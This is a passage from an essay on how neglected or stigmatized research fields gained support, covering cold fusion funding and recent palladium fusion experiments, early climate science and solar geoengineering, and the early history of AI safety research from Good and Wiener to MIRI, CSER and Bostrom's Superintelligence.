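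Google's cold fusion programme began around 2015, after two of its engineers concluded that known renewable sources wouldn't be enough to stop climate change. The company spent about $10 million on roughly 12 projects and kept them confidential until *Nature* published the negative results in 2019.

The programme reduced the risk to researchers whether or not they found cold fusion. While it was confidential, colleagues could not ridicule them for taking part. The teams also developed better instruments for measuring heat and ways of packing hydrogen into metals, which gave them something to publish when the main search failed. The chemist Curtis Berlinguette, lead author of the *Nature* paper, said that before 2015 he hadn't known enough about cold fusion to have an opinion. By 2021 his group's web page listed cold fusion as the kind of risky project he liked to work on.

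Other organizations followed. The European Union gave almost €4 million to HERMES, whose official description mentions Google, and €5.7 million to a second project, CleanHME. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that his team "got our impetus" for a new study from Google's paper, and that people had considered such work "a career ender". His statement is better evidence of Google's influence than the timing of the European grants, although Price thinks NASA's research on fusion in metals also encouraged the Navy. The main preprint archive for physics also began to accept papers on cold fusion, after refusing them for many years.

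ARPA-E called for proposals to study low-energy nuclear reactions in September 2022. Its *Exploratory Topics* (2022) offered about $10 million in total for projects lasting up to 30 months. The agency chose eight teams in February 2023, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). In ISCMNS's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR*, the agency's director said the teams would try to establish whether the field had promise or to "conclusively show that it does not".

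ARPA-E encouraged teams to look for neutrons and other radiation rather than heat. Heat is easy to mismeasure, and even a correct measurement doesn't prove that a nuclear reaction occurred. The agency also required peer review and paid specialists to help the other teams with measurements. ARPA-E (2025) lists $1.15 million for Texas Tech, where Duncan's laboratory analyses materials and detects nuclear products. These arrangements supply some of the scrutiny that Goodstein found missing.

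Funding is still small. *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency will spend that amount on fusion technologies over 18 months.

### What the 2025 and 2026 experiments found

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that electrochemistry can increase the rate of fusion in palladium (University of British Columbia, *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*, 2025). The group fired deuterium ions at a palladium target, which causes some fusion by itself, then used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the metal from the other side. The extra deuterium gave the beam more nuclei to hit, and the fusion rate rose by 15% (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025).

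The machine produces about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia, so it would have to perform 15 billion times better to break even. Fleischmann and Pons used no beam and claimed to get more energy out than they put in. Ball says in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the two experiments are nothing alike and that the new one does not vindicate the old.

The paper shows that researchers can now publish work on palladium, deuterium and electrochemistry in the journal that once mocked cold fusion. Its first author, Kuo-Yi Chen, was a postdoc, and postdocs usually have the most to lose from working on an odd subject.

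Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, used a similar arrangement with much slower ions. Slower ions are less likely to overcome the repulsion between nuclei, so the fusion rate should fall steeply towards zero. It fell at first but levelled off below about 2,000 electronvolts, in titanium as well as palladium. At the lowest energy, the rate was about a billion billion times higher than theory predicts for nuclei without electrons around them.

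That factor is so large because the predicted rate is so close to zero. Karahadian and colleagues' signal and background figures imply that, at the weakest points, their detector recorded about one fusion proton every ten hours, compared with one false count every six days. A run of 12 to 24 hours would have caught only one to three protons, so repeating these measurements in other laboratories would be valuable. Even if the detector missed 999 of every 1,000 protons, producing a watt of heat would take about 30 trillion times as many fusions.

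With the beam off and only the electrochemical cell running, the arrangement closest to the 1989 experiment, the team detected no fusion above background. Messinger and colleagues cite an earlier report from the team as a sign that ARPA-E's programme is producing the rigorous evidence of radiation that the field lacked. The team has produced good evidence that metals affect fusion, but not that fusion happens in metals without a beam.

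Berlinguette and Jeremy Munday, an author of the 2026 paper, both co-wrote Google's 2019 paper. Google's programme therefore attracted at least two researchers who kept working on fusion in metals, though on questions that other physicists find easier to accept. The subject is also gaining ordinary uses. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering a method that uses fusion in metals as a radiation source people can switch on and off.

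### Price's argument for a lower bar

Price argues that scientists should have kept investigating cold fusion even if they thought it was very unlikely to be real. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of being wrong when deciding how much evidence to demand. Emergency rooms treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts demand strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong.

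Price thinks wrongly dismissing cold fusion, and so losing a source of clean energy, would be far worse than spending some time and money on a mistake. A small chance that the effect is real should therefore be enough to justify looking for it. He suggests 5% as a generous threshold.

Messinger and colleagues apply this argument to the 1989 panel, which asked whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion. They think that, with so much at stake, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it. But the panel did support modest funding for careful experiments, which is close to what the argument requires. The department's failure to fund any such work after 2004 is more open to their criticism.

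By expected value, even a small chance that cold fusion is real seems enough to justify research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, and that a $10 million programme would certainly produce a working technology if the effect were real. The programme would be worth its cost if the chance that the effect was real exceeded 1 in 100,000. If the programme had only a 10% chance of succeeding when the effect was real, the threshold would rise to 1 in 10,000, still far below 5%.

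High stakes alone don't justify funding cold fusion, since even the inventor of a perpetual motion machine can claim them. Giving $10 million to each of 1,000 fringe projects would cost $10 billion. Solar power, batteries and conventional fusion serve the same need for clean energy and have better odds. Supporters of cold fusion would have to show that the next $10 million would achieve more in their field, perhaps because so few competent people have studied it.

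A funder who readily starts projects also needs a rule for when to end them. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that cold fusion is real, and she pays for a search that would have a 50% chance of detecting it if it is. If the search finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 2.6%. If the search had only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, her estimate should fall only to about 4%. Google's teams could not create the conditions that supporters consider most promising, so their failure to find cold fusion should lower the estimate only modestly. Supporters could make their claim easier to test by saying in advance which negative results would persuade them to give it up.

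### Rossi's reactor and other predictions

Price asked only that the bar for investigation be low, but he was also too ready to believe particular claims. His 2015 essay relied heavily on Andrea Rossi's reactor, citing two reports by Swedish and Italian physicists, a new US patent, and encouraging news from a long trial in Florida. That December, *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) criticized the essay and cited the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had rejected Rossi's claims a year earlier.

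The critics were right to be suspicious. The expert who monitored the Florida trial reported that Rossi's reactor produced many times the energy it used, but his American backer, Industrial Heat, didn't believe the report and refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, and the two sides settled out of court in 2017. Price later acknowledged evidence that Rossi had been dishonest, especially with Industrial Heat.

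Price had also bet several critics that either Rossi or the American company Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019 three physicists judged the bets and ruled against him on both. He later gave at least an 80% chance that Clean Planet, a Japanese company, had devices that produced large amounts of unexplained heat. The company was developing industrial boilers with a major manufacturer and, according to a Japanese business website, planned to sell them in 2023. In their 2026 history, Messinger and colleagues, including Price, were still waiting for Clean Planet or anyone else to release a working prototype.

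The argument from inductive risk needs only a small chance of success, so these failures don't refute it. The physicists who judged the bets were more open to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. But the failures are a good reason to discount supporters' estimates of the chance of success, including those in the 2026 history. Two of its three authors belong to a team that ARPA-E funds, and both received money from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president has invested in Brillouin. Messinger and colleagues disclose their funding and call their history "partial" in both senses of the word.

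Price recommends that scientists learn to consider the stakes when they dismiss a claim, recognize when a subject's reputation is affecting their judgement, avoid insults such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", and remember that their own firm beliefs may be wrong. Critics would lose little by dropping the insults. They could still say that a claim is false and explain why, and nobody would have to fund or believe anything.

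In 2015 he also suggested a prize for the first reliable replication of Fleischmann and Pons's results. A prize suits a field with many claims and few dependable results, because the sponsor pays out only if someone succeeds. But it would do little for a young researcher, who needs a salary during years of failed attempts and something to publish if the effect turns out not to exist.

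## Case history: early climate science and climate engineering

The few people who said before 1950 that burning coal and oil would warm the planet were right. The evidence mostly suggests that their idea was held back because other scientists thought it was wrong, for reasons that were sensible at the time, and nobody was paying them to check it. Stigma seems to have mattered less.

### Why meteorologists doubted Callendar

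In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. A few years later, an experiment by the physicist Knut Ångström seemed to refute him. Ångström's assistant passed infrared radiation, the heat that the ground gives off, through a tube of carbon dioxide. Removing a third of the gas barely changed how much radiation got through. Water vapour also seemed to absorb the same wavelengths. If the two gases already blocked all the radiation they could, adding carbon dioxide would not warm the Earth further.

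This argument leaves out the layers of the atmosphere. Heat escapes into space from high, thin, dry air, and extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which it escapes. The higher air is colder and gives off less heat, so the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives. Arrhenius wrote a long reply about the importance of the upper layers, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (American Institute of Physics, 2026).

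Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the idea that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938). He estimated that people had added 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century and that three-quarters of it was still there, warming the planet by about 0.03°C per decade. Temperature records showed a rise of about 0.05°C per decade.

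The Royal Meteorological Society published the paper in its journal, followed by critics' comments. Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". He added that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how air circulation affects the absorption of radiation, as Perkowitz (2021) recounts in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate*.

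That remark was about Callendar's standing, but most of the objections were about his science. Old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable, because a nearby factory or even a flock of sheep could affect them. The oceans held 50 times as much carbon as the air and might absorb any excess. Callendar had also ignored the heat that rising air carries upwards, and the possibility that more clouds would form in a warmer, damper world and reflect sunlight. Weart concludes that the scientists who dismissed him "were reasoning well enough".

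Simpson turned out to be partly right. Archer (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, finds that Callendar's figures for carbon dioxide and temperature agree well with modern ones, but that the human influence on climate probably didn't exceed natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar had found a real effect, but the warming he took as evidence of it was mostly natural.

Callendar's low status probably mattered less than it seems, because scientists with better credentials did no better. Arrhenius won a Nobel Prize for other work, and his climate theory still gained little acceptance. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 4°C. Hardly anyone noticed, partly because he published in a journal that few meteorologists read. Callendar got more attention. Climatology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s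 routinely mentioned him, and he published about three dozen more papers before he died in 1964.

Histories based on published work omit any students who found the subject embarrassing and chose another. But there is little sign that those who worked on it lost standing, so "obscure" describes it better than "stigmatized". Climatology as a whole also had low prestige. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025) describes it as a stagnant field of regional statistics until the middle of the century, when many climatologists still thought "climate change" was a contradiction in terms.

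In the 1950s, scientists answered the main objections to the idea that carbon dioxide could warm the climate, largely with money meant for other work. Weapons engineers needed better data on infrared radiation, and the new data showed that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb it in narrow lines with gaps between them. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to model the atmosphere layer by layer and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3–4°C of warming. He did this as a diversion from his regular work for weapons engineers. The oceanographer Roger Revelle realized that seawater chemistry limits the ocean surface to about a tenth of the extra carbon dioxide that a simple calculation suggests it can hold. Weart (1997) calls the discovery of global warming largely a matter of luck. Scientists needed instruments, computers and enough freedom to pursue a side interest,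 but they did not need anyone to make the subject respectable first.

### Keeling's dull measurements

Callendar's critics had doubted that carbon dioxide was rising. Charles Keeling, a postdoc at the California Institute of Technology, settled the question by measuring the gas far more precisely than most of his seniors thought worthwhile. *Money for Keeling* (American Institute of Physics, 2024), also by Weart, describes how he paid for the measurements.

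Keeling's first funding came from a foundation that car and oil companies had set up to study smog. Revelle then hired him at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography with funds from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, and his carbon dioxide measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, began in 1958. When the money ran low that November, the chemist Hans Suess offered about $10,000 of his own funding and turned to the Atomic Energy Commission to replace it. In 1960 Keeling reported that carbon dioxide was rising.

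Suess could do this because agencies at the time let scientists spend grants much as they chose. A young researcher with an unfashionable project had to convince only a few senior people. Keeling found it harder to get support once he depended on formal reviews and government budgets. Cuts in the early 1960s ended his measurements in Antarctica, and the Mauna Loa record has a gap for part of 1964. Officials at the National Science Foundation wanted striking new results and told him they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. In 1979 a reviewer grudgingly supported one of his proposals but remarked that monitoring was expensive.

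These people thought Keeling's work was worthy but boring, much as scientists regard repeating other people's experiments, but none of them thought he was a crank. Their attitude nearly ended one of the most important records in science over a sum that Weart puts at barely $200,000 a year. The funding remained insecure even after the record became famous. In 2013 Keeling's son Ralph, who had taken over the work, had to ask the public for money to pay salaries. In July 2025, UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* reported that the Trump administration planned to defund the observatory.

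### What built the field

Keeling's data and Plass's calculations gave scientists better reasons to take warming seriously. Computer models did too, and they also let weather modellers work on a question that mostly chemists and oceanographers had studied. In 1967, researchers at Princeton doubled the carbon dioxide in a model that reproduced the Earth's main deserts and winds, and the simulated planet warmed by a couple of degrees.

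Endorsements had less effect on budgets. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended measuring carbon dioxide for at least several decades, but this brought only minimal funding, and by 1970 Keeling's programme was again in danger. Funding for climate monitoring roughly quadrupled between 1971 and 1975, after the environmental movement had made pollution a public concern. From 1977 to 1980 the carbon dioxide budget at what became the Department of Energy doubled three times, partly with money moved from other agencies.

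In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed climate models and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C. Researchers used the estimate for decades but, as with SETI, the endorsement of eminent scientists didn't protect the field's funding. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to stop the Department of Energy's spending on carbon dioxide monitoring. Embarrassing press coverage and a congressional hearing led by Al Gore saved the monitoring, but the rest of the department's new climate programme ended.

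The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has probably done more for the field's standing than any other institution. Its authors review the published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. A scientist can then cite a conclusion that nearly every country has accepted, instead of defending an alarming claim alone. Since the IPCC doesn't pay its authors, any effect it had on recruitment came mostly through standing and through government grants for related research. It can't explain the field's early growth, because by 1988 Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide for 30 years.

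The IPCC's authority did not protect every author from personal attacks. After its 1995 report attributed warming to human activity, critics in industry targeted Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter.

### The cost of sounding alarmed

By then scientists could safely study climate change, but warning the public about it could be risky. In the hot summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that human-made warming had begun. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) credits a few outspoken scientists with making the public fully aware of the problem that summer, and says that scientific discussions then became entangled with political fights over the costs.

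Soon afterwards, the journalist Richard Kerr reported on a conference where climate scientists discussed Hansen's testimony. Participants told him that in a secret ballot "most people would say the greenhouse warming is probably there". They were bothered by a scientist "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". They seemed to know what their colleagues thought, so this wasn't pluralistic ignorance. They may have been protecting their credibility, like the honest advisers in Morris's model. They may also have felt that "probably" was too weak a basis for telling Congress that warming had begun.

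In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen quotes these remarks and argues that fear of seeming alarmist keeps scientists from stating dangers plainly. He calls one form of this the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer had warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed more authoritative to others, and he believed they were more successful at getting grants. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized parts of the paper.

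He may have lost that grant for another reason, since the department's new leaders were trying to cut climate research anyway. They may have disliked his conclusions or been short of money, and the technical criticisms may have been sincere.

The same difficulty affects Hansen's main example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea level rise of 18–59 cm this century, leaving out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets. Hansen thought that a rise of several metres was nearly certain if emissions kept growing. For example, if the ice sheets added 1 cm between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, they would have added about 5 metres by 2095. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time or show that reticence was keeping glaciologists from agreeing with him in public. Richard Alley, one of the IPCC's authors, gave the simpler explanation that they left out rapid ice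 loss because they didn't know enough to estimate it.

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for reticence among climate scientists by reviewing earlier studies that had compared IPCC projections with what later happened. The 2001 report, for example, had projected that sea levels would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but they rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Brysse and colleagues concluded that projections were more often too low than too high. They suggested that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions because their profession values restraint and because they fear attack.

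They also interviewed ozone scientists, Antarctic specialists and scientific assessment authors between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those the IPCC published. Another ozone scientist, Neil Harris, thought the treatment of Santer had made later authors more cautious.

NASA had learned a similar lesson in 1992, when it warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

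The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. attacked the study in *Science is the Shortcut* (2013). He counted 11 comparisons in it, of which five were accurate, five too low and one too high, and pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings. He also quoted Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair, who had said the mistakes people found in that report all seemed to exaggerate the impact of climate change.

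Pielke's count slightly favors Brysse and colleagues. By their own account, the first IPCC report's temperature projection was also too high, which makes four projections accurate, five too low and two too high. If errors in both directions were equally likely, at least five of the seven inaccurate projections would be too low about 23% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since three of them concern sea level. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of a general bias. The interviews are better evidence that some authors understated what they believed, though not of how many did.

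Five days after Pielke published his critique, the journal that had published the study asked him to leave its editorial board. The editors said they wanted to give other scientists a turn, but Pielke (2013), in *Interesting Timing to be Removed from GEC Editorial Board*, found the timing suspicious because no journal had ever asked him to leave mid-term. If he was right, climate scientists could also be penalized for accusing colleagues of exaggerating the case for reticence.

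This evidence concerns what climate scientists felt able to say, and shows little about why people entered the field or stayed out. The field kept growing while its members worried about sounding alarmist. A young scientist who disliked controversy could still study clouds or sea ice and leave communication with governments to the IPCC.

### Crutzen's essay on cooling the planet

Research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight was more clearly taboo. The best-known method is to put sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective particles. Volcanoes do this too, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C on average the following year.

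Presidential advisers suggested spreading reflective particles on the oceans in 1965, and the National Academy of Sciences discussed reflecting sunlight in 1992, but very few people researched the idea. In 1999 Govindasamy Bala and Ken Caldeira, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, began testing it with a climate model. They found that dimming the Sun by 1.8% would largely cancel the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), Bala recalls that the subject was taboo then, and that Caldeira expected the scientific world either to forget their paper or to celebrate it in the distant future.

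Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ozone, took up the idea of cooling the planet with sulphur particles in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006). He argued that air pollution was killing more than 500,000 people a year but also cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, so cleaning the air would make warming worse. Particles stay in the stratosphere for a year or two but in the lower air for only about a week, so a few per cent of the sulphur pollution would provide similar cooling if it were released in the stratosphere. Crutzen estimated the cost at $25–50 billion a year. He wrote that cutting emissions was by far the better solution, but that research on his proposal "should not be tabooed".

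Crutzen had doubted climate engineering schemes until two years earlier. He told Stafford (2006) in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* that he was acting out of "desperation" at the lack of international action on emissions. According to The Independent (2006), some scientists opposed publishing his essay in a peer-reviewed journal because they feared it would encourage people to treat the symptoms of climate change instead of the causes. The journal *Climatic Change* published it alongside six critical commentaries.

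Lawrence and Crutzen (2016), in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, say that the special section helped to break the taboo and that publications have since "proliferated". The literature was still small in 2007, when the climate modeller Ben Kravitz entered the field as a graduate student and read every published paper on geoengineering in a couple of days. At 25 papers a day, that would be about 50. Kravitz is now a professor and coordinates an international comparison of geoengineering models.

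Crutzen fits the theories that predict a person of very high standing can safely go first. Declan Fahy, who studies scientists as public figures, thinks the essay was influential mainly because Crutzen wrote it. But Lawrence wrote one of the commentaries, so he and Crutzen may overrate the importance of an event they took part in. The political scientist Ina Möller notes that interest was already growing in 2003 and 2004, when the US National Research Council, the US Defense Department and Britain's Tyndall Centre organized workshops and reports. She thinks these workshops and reports were probably at least as important as the essay, and that Crutzen makes an ideal figurehead for a change that had several causes.

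Counting papers before and after 2006 can't isolate the effect of Crutzen's essay, because the essay, the workshops and growing alarm about emissions all came within a few years. A better test would compare papers on reflecting sunlight with papers on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Alarm about emissions should have increased both, but Crutzen's essay argued only for reflecting sunlight. If papers on that subject increased much faster, especially if most were by researchers who were new to it and cited Crutzen, the essay probably mattered a great deal. This test still couldn't separate the effect of his reputation from that of his new argument about air pollution.

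### The fear of weakening emission cuts

The scientists who opposed Crutzen's essay worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when something reduces the consequences. If voters and oil companies believe a cheap technology can cool the planet, they may do less to cut emissions. Some climate scientists also think the technology itself is dangerous. Pierrehumbert (2017) writes that it has "truly terrifying implications". These objections assume the method might work well enough for someone to use it, which makes them very different from the ridicule that SETI faced.

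In *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner answers the moral hazard objection by comparing the technology to seat belts, which might make some people drive faster. Driving faster can be a reasonable response to wearing one, and it is seldom a good argument against seat belts. He also thinks people blame moral hazard for behaviour that has other causes. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the benefits of burning fuel go to the people who burn it, while later generations bear much of the harm.

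Avoiding the research did not produce emission cuts. Emissions were already rising when hardly anyone studied the subject, before Crutzen wrote in 2006, and by 2025 they had reached a record more than 25% above their 2006 level. They might have risen less without the research, but nobody can tell from the totals. Research could also make the technology less tempting by finding serious side effects. Experimenters can test part of the fear that research weakens efforts to cut emissions by telling a random half of a group of voters about the technology and comparing the two halves' support for cuts, although governments and companies might react differently.

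### Laboratories, city councils and state bans

In 2025 Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Computer modelling of climate engineering is routine and has its own international projects, and many researchers study the politics and ethics of the technology.

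Outdoor tests are much harder to carry out. Harvard researchers spent years planning to release a small amount of material from a high-altitude balloon. They called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from Saami representatives and environmental groups, and ended the project in 2024 without a release. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. In 2024, Tennessee also banned the release of substances to change the weather or sunlight, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2025. Some supporters of such bans believe the conspiracy theory that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed in secret.

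Crutzen's prestige influenced journal editors and other scientists, but it does little to help researchers persuade a city council or a state legislature. A student who wants to model the effects of reflecting sunlight can find supervisors, collaborators and journals, but testing it outdoors also requires a place where the experiment is legal and the neighbours will accept it.

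## Case history: AI safety, 2000 to 2026

Two respected mathematicians warned around 1960 that people might lose control of intelligent machines, but no research field grew out of their warnings for another 40 years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one and set off an "explosion". He thought this might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", so it would be important to give machines the aim of serving people.

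Norbert Wiener of MIT, the founder of cybernetics, described the danger in more detail in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Programs that learned checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A fast machine might do its damage before anyone could intervene, so people had to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted, which is essentially what is now called the alignment problem.

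Very little happened next, and a more likely explanation than stigma is that neither Wiener nor Good gave researchers anything to do. In 1960 nobody had a dangerous machine to study or a method for giving one the right aims. Callendar's theory of global warming similarly had to wait for better data and computers. Stigma is a poor explanation because Wiener was famous and *Science* published his article. He complained that many people "pooh-poohed" such dangers, but he meant the general public, who assumed that a machine could do only what someone had put into it.

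### The early years outside universities

The first organization devoted to the problem was the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2000. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had never been to university. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that "the Singularity" is one name for Good's intelligence explosion. The word also linked the institute to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology.

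The field's association with futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had some basis. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he had read one of Kurzweil's books more than 20 years earlier and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, thought his forecast was crazy.

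David Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes joining Bengio's group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013 and keeping quiet about this fear at first, because he didn't know how people would react. One evening a labmate asked what would happen after AI surpassed humans. Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. In Goffman's terms, his answer moved him from discreditable to discredited. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared discussing it would hurt their careers.

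Legg's doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize, Google bought his company, and Krueger became a professor. Their success doesn't mean the fear of reputational harm was groundless, since people who gave up would not be telling these stories. Before he arrived, Krueger thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might look forward to AI replacing humanity, or might never have considered the question. He found that they mostly hadn't considered it, which had little to do with fear.

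Someone who did want to work on the problem would have struggled to find a job. In 2013, the Singularity Institute dropped the awkward word "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, with improving the institute's reputation among donors and its relations with AI researchers. Yet according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), fewer than five people worldwide were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. A year later, MIRI still had a research team of three and could afford to hire one or possibly two more people.

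### A sceptical panel and a joke about Mars

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, many of them among the best-known AI researchers. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Members linked such worries to popular novels and films, and suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were.

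The panel justified its calm on technical grounds, saying that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. It also agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and an analysis of its risks. The panel had therefore called for something close to alignment research. But lukewarm approval from eminent people, mixed with scepticism about the main concern, was not enough to start a field, and five years later almost nobody was doing this research full-time.

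Andrew Ng, a member of the panel and later chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal. He said in February 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". The joke was more memorable than this explanation. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated it at a conference the next year.

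AI has since advanced much faster than Ng expected. But in 2015 he was questioning whether anyone could make progress on the problem, and that argument deserves an answer even from people who disliked his joke.

### Reasons to keep a distance

Critics could fairly say that early work on AI risk had little testable content. It concerned machines nobody knew how to build, so no experiment could prove it wrong, and a mathematical result about an idealized agent might not apply to the systems engineers eventually built. A young researcher who spent five years on it might have nothing to show other computer scientists.

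Some of the most telling criticism came from people who took the risk seriously and had little reason to fear being linked to the subject. In 2009 Shane Legg thought that the Singularity Institute wanted one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes him comparing this to betting on one horse and predicting "almost certain failure". He wanted to fund several teams and stop funding those that made no progress.

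In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, and the researchers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met MIRI's leaders. Karnofsky began by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy was, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). If sympathizers like these avoided MIRI's research, doubt about its methods must have been part of why others did too.

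But these objections were to one small organization's approach, and they don't explain why so few university researchers tried another, such as the verification work the AAAI panel had suggested. Karnofsky's organization, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), looked into why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. The inquiry might have helped distinguish embarrassment from doubt and indifference while people still remembered their reasons. According to the funder's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it paused the inquiry when it heard about a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico.

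### A centre in Cambridge and a book from Oxford

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was the first organization in this history to treat reputation as a problem to solve. Price, Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn planned it in 2012 as a "reputational counterweight" for neglected risks. They hoped this would also help them identify risks that didn't deserve attention. The plan drew on Price's argument about inductive risk.

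At first the centre had a prestigious name but little money. MIRI reported in July 2015 that several large grants had recently allowed the centre to begin hiring. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, an official account of the centre's influence, lists staff who started in April 2015, September 2015 and January 2016, which fits MIRI's report. Before then, the centre could make the subject sound more respectable to students but could offer few of them work.

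A famous university's support can also end. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed in 2024. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) describes its staff as "polymaths and eccentrics" who had seeded entire fields of study, and notes that the institute had detractors as well as fans.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argued that AI might become far more intelligent than people and then wipe them out. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they considered ignorant speculation, and thinks they engaged with the topic only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio, his supervisor, said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio later sent the group a recording of a radio interview in which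 he played down the danger, and Krueger disagreed by email. The argument ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

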